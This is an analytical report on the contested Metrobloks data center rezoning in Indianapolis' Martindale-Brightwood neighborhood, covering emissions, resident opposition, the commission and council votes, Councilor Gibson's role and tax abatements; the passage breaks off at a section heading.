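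According to the same documents, the generators would be "hospital-grade" and "low-emissions". For generators, "hospital-grade" usually describes an exhaust silencer, so it is mostly a promise about noise. "Low-emissions" has no fixed meaning. Under federal standards, large emergency generators may meet the older Tier 2 limits, which allow nearly ten times as much nitrogen oxide as Tier 4. The engineer in the Linn Valley article advised requiring Tier 4 controls. Metrobloks' reported promises are much less specific than those in DC BLOX's *Commitments Draft* (2026), which include a particulate filter on every generator and double-lined fuel tanks with alarms.

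Metrobloks would probably need a state air permit. The DC BLOX draft refers to one from the Indiana Department of Environmental Management, for a project with similar capacity but 56 generators, and a rough calculation suggests Metrobloks' 36 generators would need one too. Regulators generally consider what equipment could emit in a year, and for emergency generators they commonly assume 500 hours of use. At full power for that long, 36 engines of the listed size could emit about 350 tons of nitrogen oxides under Tier 2 limits, or about 37 tons under Tier 4. Indiana generally requires a permit at 25 tons. Testing would emit at most about 21 tons, even with Tier 2 engines at full power, and Metrobloks could accept a legal cap on running hours, but that cap would normally be part of a permit.

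This makes the classification problem in the planning file more serious, because the project would be heavy industry under the city's guidance if it needed a permit. The calculation relies on a generator size from a trade listing, and the state would decide whether a permit is needed. Even so, staff should have asked whether the project needed one before finding that it aligned with the plan.

City staff don't describe a model of how exhaust would spread, so the city's analysis of air is less detailed than its analysis of noise. A long power failure, when many engines would run together for hours, is probably a bigger concern than the scheduled tests. A permit could limit total emissions and require records, but it wouldn't necessarily require a monitor outside the nearest houses.

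### What has to wait until the plant runs

The data center's actual effects will depend heavily on its tenants. Baxtel's listing offers space for racks, the cabinets that hold computers, that draw 150 kilowatts or more each, with liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. A building full of these racks would run hotter and closer to its limit than one full of ordinary business servers, and no model can predict which tenants will come. The equipment could also change, since the site plan is conceptual and the acoustic model is preliminary.

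Early measurements could also be falsely reassuring, because the first 7.2 MW is about a seventh of the planned IT load. A good monitoring plan would repeat the sound measurements as each phase opens, at night and in hot weather, and at least once with the generators carrying a full load. It would also compare metered electricity and water use with what Metrobloks told the city. Officials could use the fifth commitment, on noise monitoring, to ask for the sound measurements.

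## What residents said and how they organized

Residents began questioning Metrobloks about pollution, bills and water before it had filed anything with the city. About 50 people came to the first public meeting on September 23, 2025, and most of those who spoke opposed the data center, according to Mirror Indy (2025). Popescu, speaking for Metrobloks, said that data centers create few permanent jobs and that those jobs require high skills. When residents asked where the cooling water would come from, he said he hadn't thought about it but would probably connect to the city's supply.

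### From the first meeting to the April rally

One Voice Martindale Brightwood, a coalition of neighborhood groups, organized that meeting. Its vice president, Cierra Johnson, became the most visible opponent of the project, and by April Mirror Indy was describing her as the group's president. Community leaders also formed a coalition called Protect Martindale Brightwood to stop the data center, and Johnson spoke for it too. Paula Brooks, environmental justice director at the statewide Hoosier Environmental Council, advised the new coalition early on, but most of the campaign's speakers were residents, pastors and heads of neighborhood groups.

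On October 13, nearly 100 people gathered and chanted at 25th Street and Sherman Drive. They closed the corner to traffic for at least an hour, according to Indianapolis Liberation Center's *Metrobloks shows it commitment to “collaborate” by filing rezoning paperwork*, an account by activists who supported the protest. Toni Ball, who had lived in the area for nearly 60 years, told Mirror Indy (2025) that the data center would raise bills and bring "more inconveniences than we already endure."

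Metrobloks filed its rezoning petition three days later. Residents had expected to meet the company again on October 21, but Brooks said it backed out and asked to see community leaders privately instead, so residents held the meeting without it. Brooks said the coalition had decided there would be "no deals done in the dark," although private talks are common in development disputes and might have won the neighborhood better terms. Johnson told WFYI that One Voice had not heard from Metrobloks since the company pulled out, and learned of the filing only later.

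Opponents then used city procedures to delay the hearing by nine weeks. A registered neighborhood organization filed an automatic continuance, a postponement it could claim without persuading the hearing examiner, which moved the hearing from December 11 to January 15. The examiner then granted a neighborhood organization's request for a second postponement, to February 12, according to the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026).

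Johnson welcomed the second delay as a chance to do more research, as WFYI's *Rezoning decision on Martindale-Brightwood data center delayed* (2026) reports. Councilor Jesse Brown spoke in favor of it at the January hearing. A week earlier, he had introduced a resolution calling on data center developers to stop using nondisclosure agreements when they meet elected officials.

The extra time let residents question Metrobloks in public once more before the examiner heard the case. The company sent a design manager, Hope Martin, and two attorneys to a meeting on February 2. Belinda Drake asked why the company would keep pursuing the project if the community didn't want it. Martin said she did not share the residents' worries and "would love to live next to one of our data centers."

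WFYI's *Metrobloks says its data center is not Big Tech* (2026) reports that when company staff suggested the plan reflected community input, Val Tate told them that residents had not put it together. Tate had the stronger argument. Metrobloks had listened to objections in September and circulated a list of commitments in October, but it missed the one public meeting where residents could have discussed that list with the company before the city reviewed the petition.

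On February 10, coalition members delivered letters asking Mayor Hogsett and the city's economic development officials to intervene. On April 1, dozens of people rallied outside the City-County Building before the commission's hearing, and several community leaders and clergy members then testified against the project.

Johnson's demands changed somewhat. In February she wanted Metrobloks to withdraw. After the commission's vote she still hoped the company would leave, but WFIU/WTIU's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026) also quotes her as open to talks that would "rework this project in a way that suits our neighborhood." A speaker named Walker, quoted in the Indianapolis Recorder, a Black community newspaper, had already argued for telling the company "here are the conditions" and pushing it toward more ethical use of energy.

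### The neighborhood's pollution and the site's

Residents' most serious argument came from their experience with industrial pollution. The area's history includes railroads, lead smelting and a factory explosion, and the industries left contamination behind when they closed, according to WFYI's *In long-polluted Martindale-Brightwood, residents challenge new data center proposal* (2025). Crews have removed large amounts of soil containing lead over the past decade, and lead water pipes are still being replaced.

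The best-known source of contamination is the former American Lead facility on Hillside Avenue. According to Mirror Indy (2025), industry used the land from the late 1880s, and companies smelted lead there for nearly 20 years. Decades later, hundreds of homes needed cleanup because of lead in the soil. Elizabeth Gore, who chairs the Martindale Brightwood Environmental Justice Collaborative, credited the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with cleaning up areas that companies had abandoned. These accounts come from journalists and residents, and the EPA's cleanup records would be better evidence of which properties had lead, how much they had, and how much remains.

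Gore also said that local children have learning disabilities because of lead in the soil. Lead harms children's brains, so this is plausible, but Gore did not cite a health study of the neighborhood. A study would have to separate the effects of lead in the soil from those of lead from other sources, such as old paint and pipes.

None of this shows that the Metrobloks site is contaminated. The smelter was on a different street. Mirror Indy and WFYI both call the Sherman Drive land a brownfield, a term for property where actual or possible pollution complicates reuse. The label doesn't show what is in the soil, but it is a reason to test it. The site's past is another reason, since old railyards and truck yards often leave fuel or metals in the ground. Popescu told residents in September that the site needed further environmental studies.

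Supporters later treated the question of contamination as settled. In an undated letter to the commission, Indy Economic Development wrote that Metrobloks had outlined "environmental remediation measures implemented on the site" at the February 12 hearing, and that city staff had validated this. But the contamination documents staff had reviewed covered only 2507 North Sherman Drive, a neighboring property outside the rezoning. Most likely, the company described work on that property and the organization took it to cover the whole site. The organization's second letter, dated April 1, omits the claim.

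Gibson made a broader claim in February, telling WRTV that Metrobloks had "ruled out environmental impacts." The company's own noise study showed that it had not ruled them out.

The residents' argument is stronger when it is about accumulated harm, because a history of lead smelting isn't evidence that a data center would pollute in the same way. People who have already lived with lead, trucks and industrial noise have more reason to object to diesel exhaust than people who have not, and the city reviews each new project separately. Johnson made this argument in November, when she opposed further harm to a community "that has already carried more than its share."

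Supporters of the project could reasonably reply that any pollution stays in the ground if a brownfield is left alone, while a developer with money can test and clean it. They seldom made this argument directly. It favors the project only if the testing is done before excavation, which can spread contaminated dust. None of the six commitments that planning staff recommended expressly requires soil tests.

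### Why this neighborhood

At the February meeting someone shouted, "Why can't you build in Hamilton County?" Hamilton County is just north of Indianapolis, and its median household income is nearly double Marion County's. Some signs at the April rally read "Data centers are the new redlining," a reference to the old practice of marking Black neighborhoods as bad risks and denying mortgages there.

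Popescu had said he chose the site for its power, fiber-optic connections and suitable zoning, and for Indiana's tax incentives. There is no evidence that he chose it because the residents are Black. But his reasons do not fully answer the objection, because earlier decisions about where industry should go gave the land its industrial zoning. A developer who looks for industrial land with good power connections in an old city will often end up beside people who already live with industry.

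The comparison with redlining is loose in one respect, since redlining kept investment out of Black neighborhoods and these residents were resisting an investment. Many of them said they wanted other investments. Rev. Fitzhugh Lyons Jr., pastor of Galilee Missionary Baptist Church, told reporters near the site on January 14 that he and his fellow clergy opposed the data center but not development. According to Mirror Indy (2026), residents had expressed interest in shops for local businesses, pharmacies and health centers.

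### Noise, bills and jobs

Residents objected to the noise of the equipment, the diesel fuel on the site and the height of the buildings. One opponent in WRTV's *Martindale-Brightwood residents encourage neighbors to speak out against proposed data center* expected up to 30 generators, fewer than the 36 shown on the site plan. Metrobloks promised a quiet operation, and the staff's conditions include sound barriers but no decibel limit.

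Residents worried that the data center would raise utility rates. Metrobloks attorney Tyler Ochs told the hearing examiner that residents "are not expected to foot the bill," but his assurance applies better to the cost of connecting the data center than to its wider effect on rates. Water was probably the opponents' weakest argument by the time of the hearings, because the closed-loop design would need very little water on site if the company kept to it.

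At the September meeting, many residents also feared higher property taxes, and in February Tate spoke of homeowners having to absorb "price cuts." A neighborhood could see both, but the same house is unlikely to see both for the same reason, because a home that loses value generally gets a lower tax assessment. The fear of falling prices fits better with the complaints about noise and height. Neither side produced an estimate of the effect on nearby homes.

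The two sides largely agreed about jobs. Metrobloks expected dozens of construction jobs and a smaller number of permanent jobs for skilled workers, and said it was "open to training and internships for local residents." Indy Economic Development's letters add a commitment to use local workers and partner with local schools, but give no number of jobs or trainees.

Shonna Majors, executive director of the Brightwood Community Center, wanted jobs that paid a livable wage. Median household income in the neighborhood was about $24,000, half the county figure, according to Mirror Indy. A few specialized jobs would do little to raise that figure, even if residents got some of them. The company's better argument was that the project would bring money to the neighborhood. Ochs told the commission that it would expand the local tax base, and Metrobloks pledged $2.5 million for housing and infrastructure.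 Johnson dismissed the pledge as "pennies in exchange for our health and well being."

### The neighborhood's plan and the missing rules

Martindale-Brightwood has a quality-of-life plan for 2025 to 2030 whose goals include environmental justice and wellness. The city certified the plan shortly before the dispute began. Johnson, Majors and Immanuel Ivey, a One Voice board member, argued that the data center conflicts with the plan. Ivey also told the Indianapolis Recorder (2025) that the project would bring residents no lasting economic benefits.

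The plan appears to have played no part in the staff's recommendation. Under "Neighborhood / Area Specific Plan," the planners wrote "Not Applicable to the Site." They did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the city had certified the document without adopting it as part of the comprehensive plan. If so, residents had good grounds to be frustrated, because they had set out what they wanted through a process the city recognized and then found that their plan had no formal weight when a developer wanted something else.

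The city's land-use plan reserves this land for industry, so some of the residents' own ideas, such as a pharmacy or a row of local stores, would also have departed from it. The city could have approved them anyway, as it has approved other commercial rezonings nearby. But stopping Metrobloks would not by itself have opened the site to the businesses residents preferred.

Opponents also pointed out that Indianapolis had no zoning category for data centers, and so no standard rules on where they could go or how they should operate. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, focused on this in his testimony on April 1. WRTV's *Black Church Coalition demands halt to incentives for data centers* describes the coalition as a group of local clergy who organized against Metrobloks. Riddick told the commission that if it allowed a project of this size in front of a grocery store,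 a library and homes, then "a data center can go anywhere."

That overstates the legal effect, since approving one rezoning doesn't oblige the commission to approve the next. Riddick was right about the practical problem, though. Without general rules, each neighborhood has to negotiate its own protections, and the results depend on what the developer offers and how hard the city pushes. For example, DC BLOX's draft noise cap has no equivalent in the six Metrobloks conditions. Gibson replied after the vote that the commission's job is to judge projects on land-use standards and that this one "met those standards." He described the commission's role fairly but didn't answer the complaint that the city had not yet written standards for data centers.

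Six other councilors (Vop Osili, Rena Allen, Dan Boots, Keith Graves, Carlos Perkins and Leroy Robinson) issued a joint statement on February 12, half an hour before the examiner's hearing. They called on Metrobloks to "pause or withdraw its pending proposals" until the city had clear rules in place, WFYI reports.

The six accepted that data centers could bring investment and diversify the economy under the right standards, according to *City-County Councilors urge stronger guardrails for data center development in Indianapolis* (Rauworth, 2026). They wanted rules on utility use and environmental protection, verified utility data, early engagement with neighbors and a "financial firewall" to protect people who pay electric bills. They also said, "We stand with the Martindale-Brightwood community," and noted that decades of industrial neglect had left residents with the burden of cleaning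 up.

The statement gave the opponents allies on the council but had no legal force. The six members were also well short of a majority on the 25-member council, and none of them represented the district.

### Who wrote to the commission

The city's file of support letters lists two from Indy Economic Development and one each from Gibson and the Indy Chamber, the regional chamber of commerce. Two more are labeled CMRCC and CIBCTC, which match the initials of the Central Midwest Regional Council of Carpenters and the Central Indiana Building and Construction Trades Council. This fits Mirror Indy's report that several labor unions wrote in favor. The other three are labeled only with the surnames Manship, Palmer and Schankerman. Apart from Gibson and possibly these three, the supporters were citywide or regional organizations, and the construction unions had an interest in the building work.

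Indy Economic Development's support drew particular attention because Hogsett chairs its board, while his office was saying that the administration stays out of zoning. Brooks concluded that the mayor must have approved of the project. The letter makes the claim of neutrality hard to accept at face value, since an organization he leads was asking the commission to approve the project, but it doesn't prove that he personally approved of it. The first letter names no individuals, only "the leadership and staff."

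Opponents filed more material than supporters. For the February hearing, the Metropolitan Development Commission (2026) posted three files of remonstrance and one of support. For April it added another remonstrance file, the opponents' appeal with a motion to dismiss the case, and documents supporting that motion. File counts are a poor measure of how many people wrote in, because one file can hold a single long report or dozens of short letters.

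The Greater Indianapolis branch of the NAACP, the national civil rights organization, changed its position on the project. On February 9, it wrote a letter supporting the project after meeting with Metrobloks. Community organizer Mat Davis and others then told the branch that most residents were opposed. Mirror Indy reported on the letter on March 6, and three days later the branch announced that it stood with residents "in their opposition to the proposed data center development."

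When Mirror Indy (2026) asked why the position had changed, the branch's president, Chrystal Ratcliffe, replied that the branch had always supported the neighborhood's leaders and residents. The Greater Indianapolis NAACP (2026) gave respect for "the community's voice" as a reason and cited no new evidence about noise, air or water. Its reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether the data center would be harmful, but it does suggest whom the branch came to regard as speaking for Martindale-Brightwood.

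### How far the opposition extended

Johnson and her allies often described the neighborhood as united against the data center. Denell Howard said in February that he had yet to meet a resident who supported it, and Majors said that "everyone says, 'No.'" Gibson said some residents had raised concerns and others were in favor. He left the February 2 meeting early, claiming that many attendees did not live in Martindale-Brightwood. At the end of the meeting, the organizers asked neighborhood residents to raise their hands, and WFYI reported that the vast majority of the crowd did.

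That is fairly good evidence on Gibson's claim about the room, but it doesn't measure opinion outside it. Fifty people at a meeting or 100 at a protest are a small part of a neighborhood of thousands, and people who feel strongly are more likely to come. The Metropolitan Development Commission's lists don't include a signature count either. The commission posted a "Signed Support Petition" for two other cases on the April 1 agenda but listed no petition under that title for Metrobloks, though the combined files of letters could contain signatures.

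The project had little visible local support, even though Metrobloks and Gibson both had good reason to bring forward residents who wanted it. Gibson obtained the March postponement partly to "inform the community more about the benefits." The support file lists at most three private individuals, and its labels don't show where they live. Some supporters may have kept quiet to avoid arguing with their neighbors, but a large group would probably have left more evidence.

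The evidence of opposition is much stronger for the neighborhood's leaders than for its residents as a whole. The heads of One Voice, the Environmental Justice Collaborative and the Brightwood Community Center publicly opposed the project, as did several local pastors. Gibson had told reporters in September that his own support was "contingent upon neighborhood leaders buying in."

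## What the voting record shows about the approval and Ron Gibson

Gibson supported the data center although neighborhood leaders did not. Between February and May 2026 he issued statements in its favor, asked the commission for a month in which to promote it, spoke for it at the April hearing and let it go through the council without a hearing of its own. He had no vote on the commission in April. His only chance to vote on the rezoning was at the May 4 council meeting, and news reports of it don't say whether he voted.

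### The hearing examiner's decision

On February 12, hearing examiner Judy Weerts Hall recommended approval of the rezoning, subject to commitments, and sent it to the commission for a decision, according to the official results in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *February 12, 2026* (2026). She granted the variances herself, including the one for the 70-foot height, and adopted the findings of fact, the written reasons that support a variance.

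This difference probably limited what elected officials could decide later. When the commission allowed a DC BLOX data center in July, the council had no role because the developer had sought a variance of use instead of a rezoning, Indy Politics reported. The Metrobloks variances covered height, setback and parking instead of use, but they most likely did not need the council's approval either. If so, the council could decide whether to allow a data center on the land but not how tall it could be.

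Weerts Hall cited the closed-loop cooling system and the company's plans for a substation, according to WRTV's *Hearing examiner recommends approval for Metrobloks data center despite community pushback* (2026). Both are fair points in the project's favor, although Metrobloks may be free to change the cooling design. Neither concerns the houses across Sherman Drive, but WRTV summarized her reasons in one sentence, and she may have given others.

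The two sides also disagreed that day about contamination. Cierra Johnson said that the lots "have environmental contaminants." Tyler Ochs, the company's attorney, answered that Metrobloks had carried out a phase one assessment in September 2025, which found no "recognized environmental conditions" and no need for further action. A phase one assessment covers a property's records and past uses and includes a site visit, but normally no soil sampling, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a clean soil test. The result is also slightly surprising for a former railyard and truck lot, which Popescu described after the hearing as a "long-vacant brownfield site."

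Gibson may have had this assessment in mind when he said in February that Metrobloks had ruled out environmental impacts. If so, he claimed far more than it could show. A phase one assessment checks for pollution already on a property and doesn't cover noise or exhaust from a future building.

Ochs also promised a soil management plan with continuous testing during construction. That goes beyond the staff's six commitments, but it comes too late for neighbors who want to know what is in the soil before anyone digs. WRTV doesn't mention any cleanup that Metrobloks had already done, which is another reason to doubt Indy Economic Development's claim that the company described one at this hearing.

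In the same session, Weerts Hall recommended that the commission deny a petition to rezone about 40 acres on West Epler Avenue from agriculture and housing to medium industry. The Metrobloks land was already industrial, which made it an easier case. Her recommendation for Metrobloks is some evidence that the project was a normal use of the site by the standards examiners apply, but those standards did not yet include any for data centers.

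### The appeal and the March postponement

Denell Howard called the recommendation insulting and hurtful, but also "invigorating and motivating." The opponents appealed, so the commission had to set the case for a public hearing. The Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing (April 1, 2026) Meeting Notice* (2026) lists it separately from eight petitions recommended for approval under the heading "no appeal." Three of the other contested cases were on the list because the applicant had appealed an examiner's recommendation to deny. Metrobloks was the only case in which opponents had appealed a recommendation to approve.

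The opponents filed a motion to dismiss with their appeal, a request to end the case without deciding it on the merits. The commission heard and approved the petition, so the motion failed in effect, whether or not members voted on it separately. Mirror Indy's account of the hearing does not mention the motion.

The commission had planned to hear the case on March 4. Early in that meeting Gibson asked for a delay, and the members agreed unanimously, as reported in WRTV's *Department of Metropolitan Development Commission approves delay in zoning decision*. Neighborhood organizations had obtained the two earlier postponements to prepare their opposition, while Gibson wanted 30 days to explain the project's benefits to the community.

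Erica Davis of the Protect Martindale Brightwood coalition thought Gibson had asked for the delay on the company's behalf. "They feel the pushback," Davis told WRTV. Nobody has produced evidence that Metrobloks requested the delay, but Gibson's explanation partly supports Davis, because he proposed to promote the project and did not mention renegotiating it.

The extra month doesn't seem to have won over many people. Five days into it, the Greater Indianapolis NAACP withdrew its support for the project and sided with the residents. Even if Gibson meant the delay to help Metrobloks, it also gave opponents four more weeks to organize.

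### The commission's vote on April 1

The April hearing lasted about two hours. Gibson spoke in favor, several clergy members and community leaders spoke against, and the commissioners asked questions. They then approved the project 6-2 without explaining their votes, Mirror Indy reported. Audience members shouted at Gibson afterwards.

The commissioners didn't explain their votes, so the tally doesn't show how they dealt with the land-use plan's condition about neighboring homes. The six who voted yes may have accepted the planning staff's reading of the plan, or they may have thought the houses across the street counted against the project but the tax revenue outweighed them. The two who voted no may have objected to the height, the lack of city rules for data centers or something else.

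Mirror Indy reported the vote count but did not name who voted which way. The Metropolitan Development Commission posted a results file and a video of the hearing, which are the places to check. The hearing notice narrows the possibilities to nine commissioners. The mayor appointed five of them: John J. Dillon III, the president; Megan Garver, the vice president; Brian P. Murphy, the secretary; Bruce Schumacher, the acting secretary; and Brigid Robinson. The council appointed the other four, Brandon Herget, Brent Lyle, Daniel Moriarty and Gregg West.

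The mayor's appointees hold a majority of the seats, but they did not approve the project alone. There are only five of them, so at least one of the six votes in favor came from a commissioner chosen by the council. By the same arithmetic, at least two of the mayor's appointees voted yes. The totals don't show whether the two groups divided differently.

The roster lists nine commissioners and no vacancy, but a 6-2 vote accounts for only eight. The ninth probably was absent, abstained or stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. A vacancy is less likely, because a later April agenda from the Metropolitan Development Commission (2026) lists the same officers and shows no sign that anyone had left.

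The Metropolitan Development Commission's *(June 17, 2026) Meeting Notice Hearing Results* (2026) is the first clear record of an empty seat. It lists seven members present, Dillon absent and one vacancy. Garver is the only person on the April roster missing from that list, so the vacant seat was almost certainly Garver's. This does not establish that Garver was also the missing vote on April 1, since someone who left by June could well have attended in April. Even with a ninth vote against it, the project would have been approved 6-3.

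The commission had shrunk further by early December, when Focal News counted two vacancies. The members due to consider the company's tax breaks on December 16 are not quite the same group that approved the rezoning, which makes the April tally a less reliable basis for predicting their vote.

### The council's approval on May 4

Gibson declined to call the rezoning down, so the council would consider it along with the commission's other recommendations, "nearly guaranteeing its passage," according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*.

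On May 4, Jesse Brown, a Democrat who represents District 13, tried to pull the rezoning from the agenda, which would have delayed the decision and required a public hearing. WFYI reported that his motion failed. In a later version of the article, it explained that only the councilor for the affected district can make the request, and that Brown does not represent Martindale-Brightwood. This agrees with the narrower rule in the 2014 bill summary, so it largely settles who may call a case down.

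The two versions leave it unclear whether members voted Brown's motion down or the person running the meeting ruled that Brown wasn't entitled to make it. The later explanation fits a ruling better. If there was a vote, a record of how each councilor voted would be the clearest evidence of who wanted a hearing on Metrobloks.

Residents opposed to the data center were in the room when the council approved the rezoning. They had been able to testify before the hearing examiner and the commission, but they never got a formal hearing before the elected council, which made the final decision. Brown said afterwards that no answer would make everyone happy, and asked why the council would not "err on the side" of holding a vote that required one. That is a good reason for even a councilor who supports the project to call the case down, because doing so doesn't oblige anyone to vote against it.

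WFYI's reports do not give a tally for the approval, and they do not state whether the clerk called the roll or whether Gibson voted. If he was present, he probably voted yes, given everything else he had done for the project. The council's minutes would confirm whether he did.

If the council approved Metrobloks as part of a batch, even a full roll call from May 4 would be weak evidence of which councilors favored it. The uncontested rezonings on the commission's April 1 agenda included 88 acres for city parks, a site for a food pantry and land for a church. Any of these that went to the council at the same time could have been in the same vote, and a councilor who disliked the data center might still have voted yes to avoid holding them up. A yes vote would be especially weak evidence of support from the six councilors who had asked the company in February to pause or withdraw.

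It is hard to know whether a separate vote would have gone differently. Eleven councilors had supported an earlier, unsuccessful resolution against nondisclosure agreements between data center developers and local officials. Carlos Perkins and Keith Graves had voted against that resolution but signed the February statement asking Metrobloks to pause or withdraw. At least 13 of the 25 members had therefore publicly backed some restraint on data center developers, just enough to overturn the commission's decision if a simple majority could do so.

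Those positions carried fairly little risk, however, since one measure was symbolic and the other was a joint statement. Rejecting a rezoning that the city's planners, the hearing examiner and the commission had all supported would have been a bigger step and could have invited a lawsuit from the developer. Some of the 13 would probably not have voted to reject it. Still, Metrobloks had reason to prefer that its case stay in the batch, and Google had withdrawn its Franklin Township proposal after the district's councilor called that case down.

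On the same night, Brown introduced a special resolution urging the commission to pause approvals of "high-impact data centers." Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026) reports that it passed unanimously. If Gibson took part, he voted for it. That would not contradict his support for Metrobloks, because the pause concerned future approvals and he had argued that Metrobloks was different from larger projects. But at a single meeting, the council had allowed one data center to proceed and asked for a halt to others, before the city had written the standards it wanted all of them to meet.

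Axios' headline overstated the result, because the measure was non-binding and the council had only asked for a moratorium. The commission still approved the DC BLOX project 6-1 on July 15, a day after Brown publicly demanded an immediate halt. The May 4 approval did not end the argument at the council either. Rauworth (2026), in *City-County Council updates*, expected discussion of Metrobloks to continue there in the week of May 18.

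### Gibson's position and the critics' answer

Gibson indicated support for the data center before he made an "affirmative vote" depend on neighborhood leaders, according to Mirror Indy (2026). In his statements from February onward quoted by WRTV, Mirror Indy and Axios, he does not mention that condition or explain why he dropped it.

On January 8, Gibson hosted a community forum with Perkins and Graves, fellow Democrats. The three discussed plans for a data center zoning ordinance and said they did not intend to ban the industry. Gibson said some data centers were bad for the community and others could be good investments, and "we've got to determine which ones are."

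Jacklyn McMillan Gunn, who lives in Gibson's district, complained that councilors were talking about learning more before they acted while Gibson was "already in support" of the data center in Martindale-Brightwood. Her criticism is fair about the order of events. Gibson could reply that a developer had filed a petition and he had to take a position on it whether or not the ordinance was ready. But he could have asked Metrobloks to wait, as Perkins and Graves did five weeks later.

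At the forum, Shonna Majors asked the three councilors why they had voted against the resolution Brown and Crista Wells had written on nondisclosure agreements. Companies often use these agreements when negotiating with local officials, and critics say the agreements keep the public from learning about a project until late in the process. Graves said the resolution didn't have "a lot of muscle," and Perkins called it "performative politics." Mirror Indy reported no answer from Gibson.

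The resolution failed 13-11. Josh Bain, a Republican, abstained because a developer was considering a data center in his district. Gibson was in a similar position and voted no. If he had voted yes, the result would have been a 12-12 tie, which ordinarily defeats a motion, so his vote alone did not decide the outcome. It was still his clearest recorded vote on data centers before the Metrobloks decision, and in it he sided against those who wanted more disclosure.

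Gibson gave the project's small scale as a reason in his letter of support, Axios reports. The project is small in land area but much less so in electricity demand. The small site also does little for the people across the street, who would still live opposite a 70-foot building.

Gibson's main argument was about the land, which he said on February 12 had not contributed to "neighborhood activity or reinvestment" for more than 40 years. This is more careful than the common claim that the lot sat empty. The record of truck and trailer parking there doesn't really contradict him, because a trailer lot adds little to neighborhood life. After the commission's vote, he told reporters that the data center would move the district "from blight to opportunity."

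Brown answered that it was too easy to set a picture of a new building beside a derelict lot and assume the building was the better use. He described the data center as an industrial building that was not meant for contact with the public "or very many workers." This is a strong reply because it applies Gibson's own test. The project would bring reinvestment through construction, taxes and the company's $2.5 million pledge, but very little neighborhood activity, because most residents would have no reason to visit a fenced building with a small staff.

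Johnson instead said the land had stayed empty "because it's full of environmental pollutants" and that its condition called for more care than the plan showed. The phase one assessment, as Ochs described it, suggests otherwise, but neither side had presented soil tests of the rezoned land, and she may be right. Another possible reason is that people had proposed more intensive uses, a transfer station and a truck terminal, and had not obtained the zoning.

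Popescu, arguing for the company, listed job creation among the ways the project would bring in revenue, while Gibson's quoted remarks are mostly about the land and the scale. Gibson was probably wise to emphasize jobs less, because both sides expected few permanent ones.

Gibson also said that residents had raised "valid questions and concerns," which had guided his review, and that he would not support the request if he believed it imposed "new or unreasonable burdens" on nearby homes or businesses. A councilor could decide in good faith that sound barriers and daytime generator tests make the burdens reasonable. It is much harder to argue that the burdens aren't new, because the site now has no bank of generators and no chillers running day and night.

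Supporting an unpopular project is not misconduct, and Gibson was entitled to conclude that the data center would be good for the district even though its most active residents disagreed. He also stated his position publicly. The stronger criticism is that he had made his support conditional on neighborhood leaders' agreement and then supported the project without it. Voters can respond in 2027, when the council seats are up for election. After leaving the January forum early, Majors wrote on Facebook that she hoped many people would run.

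### The claim that he voted in April

At about 12:45 a.m. on Monday, April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. Gibson said that a note left at the door read "No Data Centers." Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident," according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home*. Indianapolis police led the investigation with help from the FBI. Council President Maggie Lewis, the council's Republican caucus and Metrobloks all condemned the attack. Police had arrested no one by the time the council approved the rezoning on May 4, WFYI reported. The note suggests that the shooter objected to data centers, but its reported text does not mention Metrobloks or any vote. Police had not publicly identified who wrote it, and the reports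 give no evidence connecting the attack to the groups that opposed the project.

The mistaken claim that Gibson voted for the data center appears in national coverage of the shooting. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) continues "after voting in favor of new data center," but Gibson never cast that vote. The article itself is vaguer. It opens by placing the shooting days after "a vote in favor," without identifying who voted, and later attributes the approval to "city leaders."

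The ABC News report *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote* (Sarnoff, 2026) correctly named the commission as the body that approved the project. Its headline is accurate, but readers could easily assume from it that the councilman voted. Local outlets were more precise. The Indiana Lawyer and Mirror Indy wrote that Gibson "spoke in favor" of the project, and Axios described his "support" for it.

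The official roster is the best evidence against the claim, since it lists all nine commissioners and Gibson is not among them. His conduct is consistent with this. He asked the commission for a postponement in March, addressed it as a speaker in April, and said in an emailed statement after the vote, "I support the Commission's decision." Reporters also could not have confused the commission's vote with the council's, because the council did not vote on the rezoning until May 4, four weeks after the shooting. As of April 6, Gibson had not yet had a chance to vote on it anywhere.

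The confusion is understandable. Gibson had talked about an affirmative vote the previous autumn and appeared at two of the commission's meetings on the case, and most people would expect a city councilor to vote on a local building project. It would have been correct in April to say that he "backed" or "spoke in favor of" the project.

Correcting the claim does little to reduce Gibson's responsibility for the outcome. A vote on the commission would have been one of nine, and the project would have passed either way. He alone decided not to call the case down, so the council never held a separate hearing or vote on the data center.

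## What the tax documents show about costs and benefits

The rezoning allows Metrobloks to build, but the company also wants a tax abatement. The commission had not voted on the abatement as of December 5, 2026. In July, Indianapolis Business Journal reported that development staff had recommended tax breaks worth $56 million. In December, Focal News put the savings at more than $183 million. No published account explains the difference. The larger figure most likely includes savings for the data center's future tenants.

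### How an abatement works

An abatement reduces property tax for a set number of years. DC BLOX, a developer that was seeking one, says in its explainer *Tax Abatements & Our Data Centers* (2026) that abatements phase out until the owner pays the full tax.

To qualify for a property tax abatement in Indiana, a property has to be in an "Economic Revitalization Area", which can be a single site. State law lets the Metropolitan Development Commission designate the area and choose the abatement's length, yearly schedule and limit, according to the commission's *Preliminary Economic Revitalization Area Resolution* (2026) for a property on East 86th Street. A building abatement covers only the tax added by redevelopment, so the owner still pays tax on the property's previous value.

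Suppose a new building adds $10 million to a property's assessed value and the tax rate is 3 percent, about the most that Indiana normally allows for business property. The extra tax would be $300,000 a year. Under a ten-year schedule that starts at 100 percent and falls by ten points a year, the owner would save $300,000 in the first year, $270,000 in the second and $30,000 in the tenth. Over the ten years, the owner would save $1.65 million of the $3 million in extra tax.

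Indiana also taxes business equipment, as "personal property", and equipment loses value quickly. Without an abatement, a 3 percent tax on machines assessed at $10 million one year and $4 million a few years later would fall from $300,000 to $120,000. With a flat 90 percent abatement, the owner would pay $30,000 and then $12,000. By the time the abatement ended, the machines might have little value left to tax, so the abatement can eliminate most of the tax they would ever produce. A building usually stays valuable after its abatement ends.

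### The July package

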